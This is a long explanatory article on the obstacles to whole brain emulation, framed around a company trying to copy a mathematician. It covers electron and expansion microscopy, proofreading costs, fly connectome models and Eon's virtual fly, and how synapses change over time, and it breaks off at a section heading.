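|---|---|---|
| Detail across the image | Finer than 10 nm | About 20 nm |
| Detail in depth | Usually 30–100 nm, set by the slice; 5–20 nm with an ion beam | About 50 nm |
| Effective speed | 100–200 million voxels a second on the fastest machines | 17 million voxels a second |
| Molecular information | Very little | Selected proteins |
| Equipment | $0.5–10 million per instrument | A standard light microscope |

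The difference in speed comes mostly from the microscopes. The fastest electron microscopes split their beam into 91 smaller ones that scan in parallel, whereas Tavakoli and colleagues used ordinary laboratory equipment. Zanichelli and colleagues think faster optics could make expansion microscopy competitive.

The gel used in expansion microscopy can swell unevenly and distort the tissue, and results vary from batch to batch. Antibodies reveal only the proteins that researchers choose to label, and nobody knows yet which ones an emulation needs. Tavakoli and colleagues trained a model to predict the location of some synaptic proteins from the structural image alone, which could reduce the number of labels. Nobody has tried expansion microscopy on anything close to the scale of a human brain.

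### Tracing and proofreading the neurons

Software then has to turn the images into a map. It first lines up each image with its neighbours, since a small shift can make a thin axon seem to stop or to continue as a different cell. Neural networks then group the voxels into neurons, but they sometimes split one neuron into pieces or merge parts of two. A split would remove some of Hallam's connections from the copy, and a merge would add connections she never had.

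Small error rates add up over a long fibre. One millimetre of axon crosses 50,000 images if they are 20 nm apart. Suppose the software makes a mistake once in every 50,000 images on average. Its chance of following that millimetre correctly is then

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{50{,}000}\right)^{50{,}000}\approx 0.37,$$

and many axons are far longer than a millimetre.

People therefore have to proofread the result. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this takes about 40 hours for the nearby branches of one pyramidal neuron, a common type of cell in the mouse cortex that is especially hard to trace. At $10 an hour, that is $400. *Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) calls manual correction the current bottleneck for larger maps, and *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, 2026) still describes proofreading as the step that limits the speed of the whole process. *ConnectomeBench2*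 also releases more than 716,000 expert proofreading decisions from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly data so that others can train software to proofread.

Google's PATHFINDER attempts to automate this work. *Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER*, by Januszewski, Templier and colleagues, describes how it divides the images into fragments of neurons, finds possible ways to join them, and assesses whether each resulting shape is a plausible neuron. Checking the whole shape can expose mistakes that look reasonable up close. For example, a reconstruction with two cell bodies is almost certainly two neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that PATHFINDER increased proofreading throughput 84-fold. That result comes from a preprint and from unusually good electron microscope images of mouse cortex, so it may not hold for other tissue or for expansion microscopy.

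With protein barcodes, tracing would depend less on following every fibre without a break. Researchers use viruses to carry genes for a set of marker proteins into the brain, and each neuron produces its own combination. After expanding the tissue, they stain it for the markers in several rounds. If two fragments on opposite sides of a damaged slice have the same combination, they probably belong to the same cell.

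Twenty-five markers, each either present or absent, give 2²⁵ combinations, or about 34 million. A human brain has over 80 billion neurons, so about 2,400 would share each barcode. Most neurons with the same barcode would be far apart, which makes the overlap less of a problem. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that only about 10 million neurons would share both a barcode and a synaptic connection with another neuron, and their positions could help to tell them apart.

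Getting the barcodes into the cells is harder. One of the better viruses for injection into the bloodstream reaches 5–20% of brain cells, and the marker proteins don't always spread evenly to the far ends of a neuron. The neurons also have to make the proteins themselves, so the company would have to infect Hallam's brain with the viruses while she was alive, which it wouldn't need to do if it improved the tracing software instead.

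### The brains mapped so far

The first connectome was that of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. White, Brenner and colleagues traced it by hand from images of several worms and published it in 1986. Researchers now have about ten worm datasets, each from a single animal. Mapping the next complete adult brain took much longer. *Researchers Create First Adult Fruit Fly Brain Connectome* (Rivera, 2024) reported the completion of the FlyWire map, which covers about 140,000 neurons and some 50 million synapses in a female fly. Others have since run simple models on it. Zanichelli and colleagues also list a fully proofread map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord.

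The larval zebrafish, with about 100,000 neurons, will probably be the next animal to have its whole brain mapped. Several teams have imaged the brain in enough detail to see synapses, and software has divided the images into cells, but as of 2025 people were still proofreading the results.

Researchers have mapped the wiring of only fragments of mammalian brains. The largest dense reconstruction from a mouse is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. According to Superinteressante's *Cientistas revelam o mapa mais detalhado do cérebro de um mamífero*, the work took more than 150 scientists seven years, and the sample was cut into 25,000 slices and yielded 1.6 petabytes (1.6 million gigabytes) of data. People have fully proofread only about 2% of the neurons.

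The largest human sample, from the temporal cortex, is also about a cubic millimetre. It contains roughly 16,000 neurons, of which people have fully proofread 104. Popular Science's *See the most detailed map of human brain matter ever created* describes axons in the sample that tangle around themselves in whorls, and the researchers didn't know their cause or function. A scan of Hallam would record such structures even if no one could explain them, but the people building a model from it would have to decide whether they mattered.

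Mapping neurons has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, compared with about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would still cost $7 billion.

Projections for the whole mouse brain differ widely. Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the report with Zanichelli, sets out two of them in his essay for Asimov Press:

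| | Wellcome Trust, 2023 | Schons |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $200–300 million for imaging, plus $7–21 billion for proofreading | About $100 million |
| Time | Up to 17 years | About five years |
| Method | 20 electron microscopes running for about five years, with human proofreading | Expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and PATHFINDER |

Schons's figure works out at about $1.40 per neuron, about seventy times less than the recent zebrafish projects. Most of the saving is in proofreading. He says PATHFINDER can process about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. If that means an hour of human work, a mouse brain of 500 mm³ would take about 7.4 million hours, or $74 million at $10 an hour. That would use nearly the whole budget and leave little for imaging, so barcodes or better software would have to cut the work further. The plan also relies on three methods that researchers have mostly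 tested separately and on small samples.

Neither projection describes a completed project. The larger efforts under way in 2025 aimed to map 10 mm³ of mouse brain, about 2% of its volume, and it is unclear whether anyone has since committed to mapping the whole brain.

### Scaling up to Hallam's brain

A cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ voxels at 10 nm. Taking a human brain as 1,200 cm³, or 1.2 million cubic millimetres, and allowing two bytes for each voxel, the image data come to

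$$1.2\times10^{6}\times10^{15}\times 2=2.4\times10^{21}\ \text{bytes},$$

or 2.4 zettabytes. The mouse sample's 1.6 petabytes, multiplied by 1.2 million, gives a similar 1.9 zettabytes. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website that accompanies their report, give about half as much, as they would if they allowed one byte per voxel. All the world's digital storage in 2025 came to an estimated 16 zettabytes. Compression helps a great deal, though. Existing methods can shrink such images 128-fold without spoiling the reconstruction, which would leave about 19 exabytes, or 0.019 zettabytes. A few large data centres could hold that.

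Imaging would take much longer to speed up. An electron microscope that sustains 200 million voxels a second would need

$$\frac{1.2\times10^{21}}{2\times10^{8}}=6\times10^{12}\ \text{seconds}\approx 190{,}000\ \text{years}.$$

At 100 million voxels a second, one microscope would need 380,000 years to scan a human brain. Finishing in a decade would take 38,000 microscopes running day and night, or 19,000 at twice that speed. At the faster speed, one microscope could scan a mouse brain in about 80 years.

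Tavakoli and colleagues used LICONN, a form of expansion microscopy, to image 0.001 mm³ in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope would take about 890,000 years to image a human brain. If faster optics allowed it to match the best electron microscopes, which image 200 million voxels a second, it would take about 76,000 years. That is less time than an electron microscope would need, because LICONN uses larger voxels.

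Proofreading looks worse. Suppose each neuron takes 3.5 hours, which is optimistic given that a mouse pyramidal cell takes 40. Proofreading 86 billion neurons would then take 300 billion hours, or 150 million people working 2,000 hours each for a year. If PATHFINDER's 84-fold improvement carried over to human tissue, the work would still take 1.8 million person-years, or about 9 million if calculated from the volume of tissue it can process in an hour. A company with 10,000 proofreaders would need between 180 and 900 years. Software would have to do almost all of this work unaided, which seems more likely than recruiting enough proofreaders, given how quickly the software has improved.

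A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's, so Schons's $100 million for the mouse would become $240 billion for Hallam, and Wellcome's imaging costs alone would become $480–720 billion. A project that size would presumably pay less per microscope by ordering thousands of identical ones. Zanichelli and colleagues compare the necessary facilities to modern semiconductor factories.

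### Why the company can't scan her alive

A harmless scan would let the company keep Hallam, test the copy against her and scan her again if something went wrong. But the methods that reach the necessary resolution require fixed tissue, and most require it to be cut into thin slices or embedded in a gel that swells. X-rays can avoid the slicing, and researchers have used them to resolve individual synapses in small pieces of fixed brain. However, the X-ray dose damages tissue, which limits the detail they can get even from dead samples, and a living brain would have to absorb that dose throughout.

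Gentler methods are far too coarse. The best functional MRI scanners distinguish volumes about half a millimetre across, 50,000 times wider than a 10 nm voxel. Lasers can image living neurons at a resolution of around 500 nm, but brain tissue scatters light. Even three-photon microscopes, which use long infrared wavelengths to reduce the scattering, reach only a little over a millimetre deep. Shorter ultrasound waves give finer detail, but tissue absorbs them more strongly, so they don't reach as deep as longer ones. The theoretical limit of ultrasound's resolution at high frequencies is around 15 to 25 micrometres, fine enough to pick out a cell body but not a synapse.

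A living brain is also harder to scan over a period of years than a dead one, because it moves with every heartbeat and keeps learning. Synapses can change within minutes, so a year-long scan would combine parts of Hallam's brain as they were at different times. A better method may still be possible, but it would have to get an enormous amount of fine detail out through living tissue without heating or damaging it, and no known method comes close.

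### Whether the structure holds the memories

Even a perfect scan would be useless to the company if Hallam's memories depended on something that fixation destroys. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked 312 neuroscientists about this in 2024. They invited researchers who had published on the physical basis of memory and people listed in the abstracts of a large computational neuroscience conference.

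Of those who answered, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist primarily of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular details. Among the biostasis practitioners in the other survey, the figure was 81%, though that was only 17 people. Only 45.6% of the neuroscientists agreed that a static snapshot of the whole brain, including its molecules, would in principle be enough to recover even one specific, non-trivial memory, such as a password or the route through a maze, and 32.1% disagreed.

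The neuroscientists surveyed gave a median probability of 41% that a well-preserved brain would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. Their answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so relatively few held a view near the median. The median probability that the structure of a preserved brain could be enough to create an emulation was also around 40%. Neither expertise nor research background made much difference to the answers.

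Only about 12% of the memory researchers and 7% of the conference group responded to the survey, and people with strong opinions about brain preservation may have been more likely to respond. One author works for a foundation that promotes preservation. A poll also can't establish how memory works, but this one does show that the published claim of a "clear consensus" on memory storage goes too far.

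The evidence from surgery partly supports the optimists. If memories survive when the brain's electrical activity stops, they can't depend on it continuing. But a chilled brain still has its receptors, ion channels and other molecules in working order, so we can't infer from its recovery whether the wiring alone would have been enough. A similar problem applies to worms that kept a learned behaviour after researchers froze and revived them, because the worms also kept their molecules. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* notes that no independent group has repeated that experiment.

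When Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked what a scan would have to measure to extract a memory, most respondents said it would need the types and locations of individual molecules in at least some cases. The choice of microscope therefore matters, because electron microscopy discards nearly all of that information, while expansion microscopy can keep it for the molecules that researchers chose to label. The company's goal is also much harder than recovering one password, since Hallam's judgement about a proof may draw on thousands of memories at once.

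## Turning a wiring map into a working model

Even if the company gets a complete, corrected map of Hallam's brain, it can't run the map as a program, because a program also needs a rule for what each neuron does when signals arrive. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) lists several things that a table of connections leaves out, including how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it, and the electrical properties that determine how much input a neuron needs before it fires.

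A wiring map also leaves out neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that can change the responses of many neurons at once. A fly's wiring is much the same before and after a meal, but a hungry fly reaches for sugar that a full one may ignore. Hallam's mathematics may have depended on whether she was rested or slightly anxious, and her connectome wouldn't show which state suited her best.

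Modellers can measure the missing values in living cells, assume them, or adjust them until the model produces some expected behaviour. The best-known whole-brain model, of a fruit fly, assumes nearly all of them.

### One rule for every neuron

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the FlyWire map into a program by treating each neuron as a single point with no shape. The program keeps track of one voltage per neuron. Excitatory signals raise it, inhibitory signals lower it, and without input it drifts back to a resting value. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires. Neuroscientists call this a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. In equations,

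$$\frac{dv_i}{dt}=\frac{g_i-(v_i-V_{\text{rest}})}{T},\qquad \frac{dg_i}{dt}=-\frac{g_i}{\tau}.$$

Here v_i is the voltage of neuron i, and g_i is its recent input, which fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds (ms). The voltage follows the input more slowly, with a time constant T of 20 ms. The resting voltage is −52 millivolts (mV) and the threshold is −45 mV. After firing, the neuron returns to −52 mV and pauses for 2.2 ms.

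When another neuron, j, fires, g_i jumps 1.8 ms later by the weight of the connection:

$$w_{ji}=s_j\times n_{ji}\times W$$

The sign s_j is +1 if neuron j is excitatory and −1 if inhibitory. Software predicts the sign from the electron microscope images by estimating which neurotransmitter, or signalling chemical, the neuron releases. n_ji is the number of synapses from j to i, and W is 0.275 mV for every synapse in the brain. Shiu and colleagues tuned only W, choosing it so that making the sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second drove one feeding neuron at about 80% of its maximum rate. The other constants came from earlier work on flies, and all 127,400 neurons share them.

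Take one neuron with two inputs. Neuron A is excitatory and has 200 synapses onto it, so A's weight is 200 × 0.275 = 55 mV. Neuron B is inhibitory and has 60, so B's weight is −16.5 mV. Solving the equations for a neuron at rest that receives a single spike of weight w gives its height above the resting voltage t milliseconds after the spike takes effect:

$$u(t)=\frac{w\,\tau}{T-\tau}\left(e^{-t/T}-e^{-t/\tau}\right)$$

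This peaks at about 0.158w after roughly 9 ms. The neuron needs a rise of 7 mV to fire. A spike from A alone would raise the voltage by up to 8.7 mV, so the neuron crosses the threshold after about 4 ms and fires. If A and B fire together, their combined weight is 38.5 mV and the voltage rises by 6.1 mV, to −45.9 mV, so the neuron doesn't fire. If B fires alone, the voltage dips by 2.6 mV and the neuron doesn't fire. The sign of B's weight matters because if the software had mistaken B for an excitatory neuron, A and B together would have made the neuron fire.

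### Testing the model in living flies

When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. The motor neuron MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis. Shiu and colleagues made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire and checked whether the activity reached MN9. It did in every run, but in only 1 run out of 100 when they shuffled the connection weights at random. The result therefore depended on the fly's own wiring, not just on having a large network.

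They then bred living flies in which red light switches on one chosen type of neuron, a technique called optogenetics. They tested 106 cell types from the brain's feeding region. The model had predicted that 11 of them would make the fly lift its proboscis, and 10 did. It had predicted that the other 95 would have no effect, but 4 of them did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But only 14 types had any effect, so always predicting "no movement" would have been right 87% of the time. The model's more impressive result is that it found 10 of those 14 with only one false alarm.

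Some of the predictions were surprising. In the model, one group of taste neurons, labelled Ir94e, suppressed feeding, although earlier work had suggested that they attract flies to mild salt. They could not overcome a very sweet taste, whereas bitter-sensing neurons could. Living flies behaved the same way. The model also made accurate predictions about the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae. Two groups of touch neurons connect directly to a key cell in that circuit, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the cell, and recordings confirmed this, although the direct connections alone might suggest that both would. In the model, three inhibitory neurons cancelled out the second group's effect.

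Altogether, the researchers could check 164 predictions, and 91% were correct. Excluding the 106-type screen, where the correct answer was usually "no movement", 84% were correct.

Some of the model's errors seem to come from what it leaves out. It failed to predict that a neuron called Phantom, which is probably inhibitory, makes flies extend the proboscis. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Phantom silences another inhibitory neuron. Their model can't reproduce this because its neurons never fire without input, so there is no activity to silence. The model also failed on Usnea neurons, which seem to act through neuropeptides, a class of slow chemical signals that it doesn't include. When the researchers blocked a gene that these neurons need to make neuropeptides, the effect on feeding was the same as silencing the neurons.

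Another weak point is the model's assumption that glutamate is always inhibitory. In flies, it can be excitatory or inhibitory, depending on the receptor. When Shiu and colleagues made it excitatory instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding, and the false alarm rate in the screen rose from 1% to 16%. Changing W by 30% in either direction did much less harm, with 85% to 88% of the predictions still correct.

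The map came from one fly and the tests used others, which may be the most important detail for the company. Mineault points out that brains are very similar from one fly to another, and that learning contributes much more to function in the mammalian cortex. The model therefore captures what flies have in common. It is evidence for what Sandberg and Bostrom call species generic emulation, but it provides little evidence about whether a map would capture what made Hallam different from other mathematicians.

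### Where the "95 percent" comes from

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu now works, announced a virtual fly that uses his model. In a post excerpted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross wrote that the 2024 model had "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". The 2024 model had no body, but Futurism repeated the figure as if it described a simulated fly's behaviour. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) claimed "91% behavior accuracy" for the new virtual fly.

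The 91% is clearly the share of the 164 predictions that held. The 95% probably comes from the screen, where 101 of 106 results were correct, but that is a guess from the arithmetic. *Муха на экране*, an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, disputes both uses. The 2024 paper does report a different 95%, the share of the model's predictions that stayed the same when Shiu and colleagues increased W by 30%, so the article is wrong to say that the paper never mentions 95%. None of these figures measures how closely a virtual fly's behaviour matches a real fly's.

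### What drives Eon's virtual fly

In Eon Systems' video, a virtual fly walks across sand towards food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how the company joined Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates chosen sensory neurons. The brain model then runs for 15 ms. Software reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands out of the brain and passes it to the programs that move the body. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the cycle starts again.

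| Behaviour | What comes from the wiring model | What people trained or set by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | One neuron's activity sets the forward speed | Controllers that learned to imitate real flies move the legs |
| Turning | Two neurons' activity sets the direction | The same controllers, and a hand-chosen link between activity and turning |
| Cleaning the antennae | Activity spreads from touch neurons to the neurons that trigger cleaning | "Dust" that activates the touch neurons, and a controller for the leg movements |
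| Feeding | Activity spreads from taste neurons to MN9 | A controller for the feeding movement |
| Vision | Almost nothing that affects behaviour | A separate visual model supplies the activity |

Eon calls the visual activity "decorative" for now, and cautions in its post that the demonstration doesn't prove structure alone can recover a fly's whole range of behaviour.

The wiring helps determine what the simulated fly does next, but not how it moves to do it. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, turn commands into leg movements, and Eon's model has none of them. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay from March 2026, argues that the brain model could be replaced by a short script that makes the fly clean if there is dust, eat if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. The video would look much the same. The brain model's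 activity still isn't meaningless, because its feeding and cleaning circuits had already passed tests in living flies, but the video adds very little to that evidence.

Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, made a similar point by building a deliberately unrealistic virtual animal, with a model of a worm's 302 neurons connected to a fly's body. They connected signals from the fly's joints to the worm's sensory neurons at random, and trained a neural network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for six legs. The result walked much like a fly. Worms have no legs, so the trained network must have learned the walk rather than getting it from the worm's wiring. The researchers think a randomly connected network would have worked as well as the worm's.

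Hallam's emulation would face the same problem. It would have no hands or voice, so the company would need a program to turn its activity into text. If that program were a language model, the program might write the proof itself.

In The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, suggests that any random network might make Eon's fly walk. He could not tell whether Eon's model was better than a random network, because the company had not published the details. Shiu replied that it was fair to say the fly is not a full copy, and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Andregg's answer, quoted in the March essay, was that uploading has levels. By that standard, according to the essay, Shiu's model was already a partial upload in 2024, and so is any other model that uses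 anatomical wiring.

The accounts also differ on how Eon joined the brain to the body. The Transmitter reports that the company used deep reinforcement learning, in which a network improves by trial and error. Eon's own post describes controllers that learned by imitation, with some links set by hand. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported in March that Eon had released code for the brain model but not for the connection to the body. According to Троицкий вариант — Наука, no peer-reviewed paper on it had appeared by mid-October.

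In 2024 Shiu and colleagues shuffled the brain model's wiring and found that sugar then almost never activated MN9. Repeating this test with the virtual body attached would be a fairly simple way to settle much of the argument, because any behaviour that survived the shuffling would not depend on the fly's wiring.

### Fly brains in video games

In September 2026, researchers published the complete wiring of a male fly's nervous system, with 166,700 neurons. People online soon connected it to Minecraft, Doom, a robot, and the virtual reality game Beat Saber. Unlike the map Eon used, this one includes the nerve cord, so it should eventually let a model control a virtual body with much less help.

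The games don't show this yet. Mineault looked for the projects' source code and concluded that most of those he could examine do not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber version's creator said it was overtrained on one song and didn't work on others. It made little use of what the virtual fly saw, so training probably supplied nearly all of its performance. Other projects train a flexible program to convert the connectome's activity into game controls, or train the connectome's own weights. Mineault writes that in such cases the connectome is "beside the point". A useful control would again be to replace the fly's wiring with random wiring and see whether the score falls.

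Mineault enjoyed the demonstrations and was glad that the public was interested, but he objected to people taking them for uploaded flies. Shiu and Andregg were answering criticism of Eon's own fly, not of these games.

### Why the worm is still unfinished

A wiring map alone does not appear to be enough to build a working model. The map of the worm *C. elegans* appeared in 1986, yet Carboncopies Foundation's *Carboncopies Connect* (2025) states that nobody has a validated working model of any brain, even one with a few hundred neurons. The foundation runs a project to improve the testing of such models, so it has some interest in stressing the problem, but Zanichelli and colleagues also report that the field has no standard criteria for evaluating emulations.

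One difficulty is that most worm neurons don't fire spikes. Their output varies smoothly with their voltage, so a modeller can't reduce each one to a threshold and needs to know how it responds across the whole range, which the map doesn't show. Another is that worm neurons also communicate through chemicals that travel outside synapses. Shiu and colleagues cite experiments that measured how activity spreads through the living worm, which the anatomical connections alone did not predict well.

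The neuroscientist Eve Marder studied small circuits in crabs and lobsters and found that neuromodulators can make the same network of neurons produce quite different patterns of activity. Knowing a circuit's wiring rules out many explanations of what it does, but several can remain possible.

Worm models have still improved. In 2024 Zhao and colleagues published BAAIWorm, which combines detailed models of the worm's neurons with a simulated body and surroundings. They used the cells' shapes and recorded activity as well as the wiring, and their virtual worm zigzags towards an attractive target much as real worms do. A wiring map alone has not achieved this. But as the digital sphinx showed, realistic movement is weak evidence that a model's neurons are right. A stronger test would be to silence the same neurons in the model and in living worms and see whether their movement changes in the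 same way.

### Fitting a model to a task or to recordings

Shiu and colleagues avoided most of the unknowns by giving every neuron the same properties. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) let the properties vary in a model of the fly's visual system. They kept the wiring fixed and used deep learning to adjust the unknown values until the network could detect motion. The model's activity then agreed with measurements from 26 studies. However, the model leaves out neuromodulation, electrical synapses and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells (Machine Learning for Science, 2024).

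This worked partly because biologists already knew that the circuit detects motion. Nobody can describe as precisely what each part of Hallam's cortex does. The company could train the whole network to prove theorems, but the network might learn to prove them in a way that has nothing to do with Hallam.

Researchers have gone further in the mouse without using wiring. In 2025 Wang and colleagues published a model of the visual cortex that they had trained on recordings of neurons in mice watching videos. It predicted the neurons' responses to new videos, and even to kinds of image that were not in its training, such as patterns of moving dots. It could also adapt to a new mouse with a small amount of extra data. Because the model reproduces the neurons' responses without copying their wiring, it is a simulation rather than an emulation. That may be enough for a designer who wants to know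 what the visual cortex computes. It wouldn't help with a preserved brain, because it needs recordings from each new animal while the animal is alive.

### Many models fit the same data

Recordings and a map can still leave the answer open. Suppose neurons A and B each have 100 synapses onto neuron C. Whenever researchers look, A and B fire together and C's voltage rises by 5 mV. If a is A's contribution and b is B's, then

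$$a+b=5\ \text{mV}.$$

If neurons A and B together produce a 5 mV response in C, each might contribute 2.5 mV, or A might contribute 4 and B 1, or A might contribute all 5 while B's synapses have no effect. All of these fit the map and the recordings, and another year of the same recordings wouldn't show which is right. But if the researchers silence A and make B fire, C's response is B's contribution, and subtracting it from 5 mV gives A's. Changing the activity in this way, called a perturbation experiment, can be more informative than only recording it.

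The differences wouldn't matter if A and B always fired together. But a new problem might make B fire alone, and the candidate models' predictions would then range from no response to 2.5 mV.

A real brain has billions of such unknowns. Engineers use the term "system identification" for working out a system's hidden properties from measurements, and they call the properties unidentifiable when the measurements can't settle them. Shiu and colleagues' model had only one free parameter, but they mention another kind of model that had 734. A model with a separate strength for every synapse in the FlyWire map would have about 50 million free parameters.

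In 2025 Beiran and Litwin-Kumar studied the problem in artificial networks, where they could check the answer. One network, the teacher, performed a task. A second network, the student, had the same wiring but started with different neuron properties. When they trained the student only on the task, its internal activity was often unlike the teacher's. When they also trained it to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, the activity of its other neurons tended to match too. Their theory can also suggest which neurons to record.

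This is good news for brain emulation, because researchers with an accurate map may not need to record every neuron. But a student in these experiments had a big advantage over a model of Hallam, since it used the same kind of equations as its teacher and an error-free wiring diagram. A model of a real brain would be missing some synapses, and its builders would not be certain which equations to use. They would also need recordings from enough different situations. In the example with A and B, recordings would not settle the matter until the two fired separately. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that passive recordings are often not enough and that modellers need data from targeted perturbations. Researchers have proposed collecting such data systematically for the worm's whole nervous system.

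### What the company could record from Hallam

No one has recorded individual spikes from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues describe three main recording methods, each with a different weakness. Electrodes are precise but reach only several thousand neurons at a time. Calcium imaging tracks neurons' activity with a fluorescent signal. It can cover nearly all of a larval zebrafish's brain or about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, but it is too slow to show every spike. Voltage imaging can show single spikes in tens of thousands of neurons. Large recordings from freely moving animals remain rare, and measurements of neuromodulators are even sparser.

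A million neurons would be about 1.4% of a mouse's brain and 0.001% of Hallam's. Recording even that fraction isn't feasible in a person, because large-scale imaging usually requires genetically altered neurons and an opening in the skull. The optogenetic experiments that worked so well in flies also need altered neurons. Surgeons could implant electrodes if Hallam had a medical reason for them, and she might agree to think about number theory while they recorded. The company would then have recordings from a few thousand neurons at best, in places her doctors had chosen.

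The company would therefore have to infer what nearly all of Hallam's neurons do from how they look. In principle, researchers could measure the electrical properties of many living neurons, in animals and in surgically removed human tissue, and then examine the same cells under a microscope. A program might learn which shapes and proteins go with which properties and apply this to Hallam's scan. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to infer function directly from structure, and datasets that contain both for the same animal are exceptionally rare. One of the largest comes from the cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, where researchers recorded the activity of many neurons before slicing the tissue.

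At a 2025 Carboncopies Foundation workshop, the neuroscientist Konrad Kording argued that working out function from data is fundamentally hard at scale, and that molecular measurements may be needed to overcome this. Expansion microscopy can provide some of these measurements.

The inference wouldn't have to be perfect. Suppose the estimated strength of each synapse is wrong by about 20%, independently of the others. For a neuron that receives 1,000 equally strong signals at once, most of the errors cancel out, and the total is off by only

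$$\frac{20\%}{\sqrt{1000}}\approx 0.6\%.$$

If the program makes the same mistake about every synapse of one kind, the errors don't cancel, and that part of the input is off by the full 20%. The fly model suggests that getting the sign wrong would be much worse, since a single wrong assumption about glutamate abolished the effect of bitter tastes. Glutamate is nearly always excitatory in the human cortex, so that mistake is unlikely, but misunderstanding a receptor or neuropeptide could cause a similar one throughout Hallam's brain.

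Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with the worm, the larval zebrafish and the fly, where researchers can collect data on wiring, molecules and activity from the same animal and find out which details matter. The Carboncopies Foundation is also building artificial brains that its engineers fully understand, so that others can test their methods against known answers. Neither approach would show the company whether its copy of Hallam was accurate. The company could compare the copy only with her notebooks, her recorded work and perhaps a few thousand neurons. If it then adjusted the copy to match the notebooks, the match would no longer be evidence that the copy works as she did.

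## Capturing how a brain learns

Suppose the company solves these problems and builds a program with Hallam's connections at roughly the right strengths. If those strengths never change, the program might recognise a colleague's voice and answer a question about prime numbers much as she would, but an hour later it would not remember the conversation.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, estimates that a frozen emulation might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. This is a judgement, since nobody has a frozen human emulation to test. People with severe amnesia can often talk and reason well, which suggests that a frozen emulation might manage a short conversation. But most of them can still learn new physical skills, which a frozen emulation couldn't do.

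Large language models seem to be a counterexample, because they can work on long tasks even though their weights are usually fixed during use. *Theory of coupled neuronal-synaptic dynamics* (2023) describes their ability to learn from text in their input as surprising, because researchers generally think such learning requires changing a network's weights. However, a language model has access to every word of its input, while a frozen Hallam would have only the current activity of its neurons, and people can keep only about seven items in mind at once.

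The copy could write notes, but it would have to reread them constantly. If it read 250 words a minute and its train of thought lasted two minutes, it could read about 500 words before it began to forget the first ones, but Hallam's proofs take months and fill notebooks. The copy also couldn't get better at using its notes, because it couldn't learn new skills.

Most existing models have fixed synapses, including BAAIWorm, the virtual worm that zigzags towards a target, and Shiu and colleagues' model of the fly. Max Schons, writing for Asimov Press, lists changes in wiring due to activity among the components that any viable emulation needs. No existing model has all the components on his list.

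### From milliseconds to weeks

Signalling is the fastest process. When Hallam hears the word "prime", spikes cross synapses in about a millisecond. A frozen copy includes signalling.

Synapses also change for up to a few seconds at a time. In a common model, a synapse has a limited store of neurotransmitter and each spike uses up a fraction U of what is available. If the store was full before a spike, the fraction available t milliseconds afterwards is

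$$x(t)=1-U\,e^{-t/\tau}.$$

If each spike uses half of a synapse's available resources (U = 0.5) and the recovery time τ is 800 ms, a second spike has only 53% of the first's effect if it comes 50 ms later, and 96% if it comes two seconds later. This is probably one reason neurons respond less to the tenth tick of a clock than to the first. Other synapses briefly become stronger with use. Because these changes are brief, a copy could include them and still form no lasting memories.

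Long-term changes in synaptic strength develop over minutes to hours. If Hallam hears a new lemma in the morning and can state it in the afternoon, some of her synapses have probably become stronger or weaker. The change is partly visible because many synapses sit on spines, which swell as the synapses strengthen and shrink as they weaken.

Rewiring, in which synapses form and disappear, mostly takes days to weeks. A month of practising a new technique might give Hallam new connections. *Rewiring of adult neural networks* (Fauth, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that rewiring continues throughout adult life. For example, neurons that lose input after damage to the retina grow extra spines, while epileptic seizures reduce the number of spines. The timescales overlap, since strong stimulation can produce new synapses within minutes.

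Modellers have often ignored rewiring, reasoning that a missing synapse has the same effect as one with a strength of zero. Fauth and colleagues point out that the two may be equivalent at one moment but not later. A synapse of zero strength can recover where it is, whereas a missing one has to grow again and might grow somewhere else. Researchers know some of the factors that make a synapse more likely to form, and that synapses on large spines tend to last longer. They still can't predict exactly where or when a synapse will appear, so a model has to treat its formation as random.

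### Working through a learning rule

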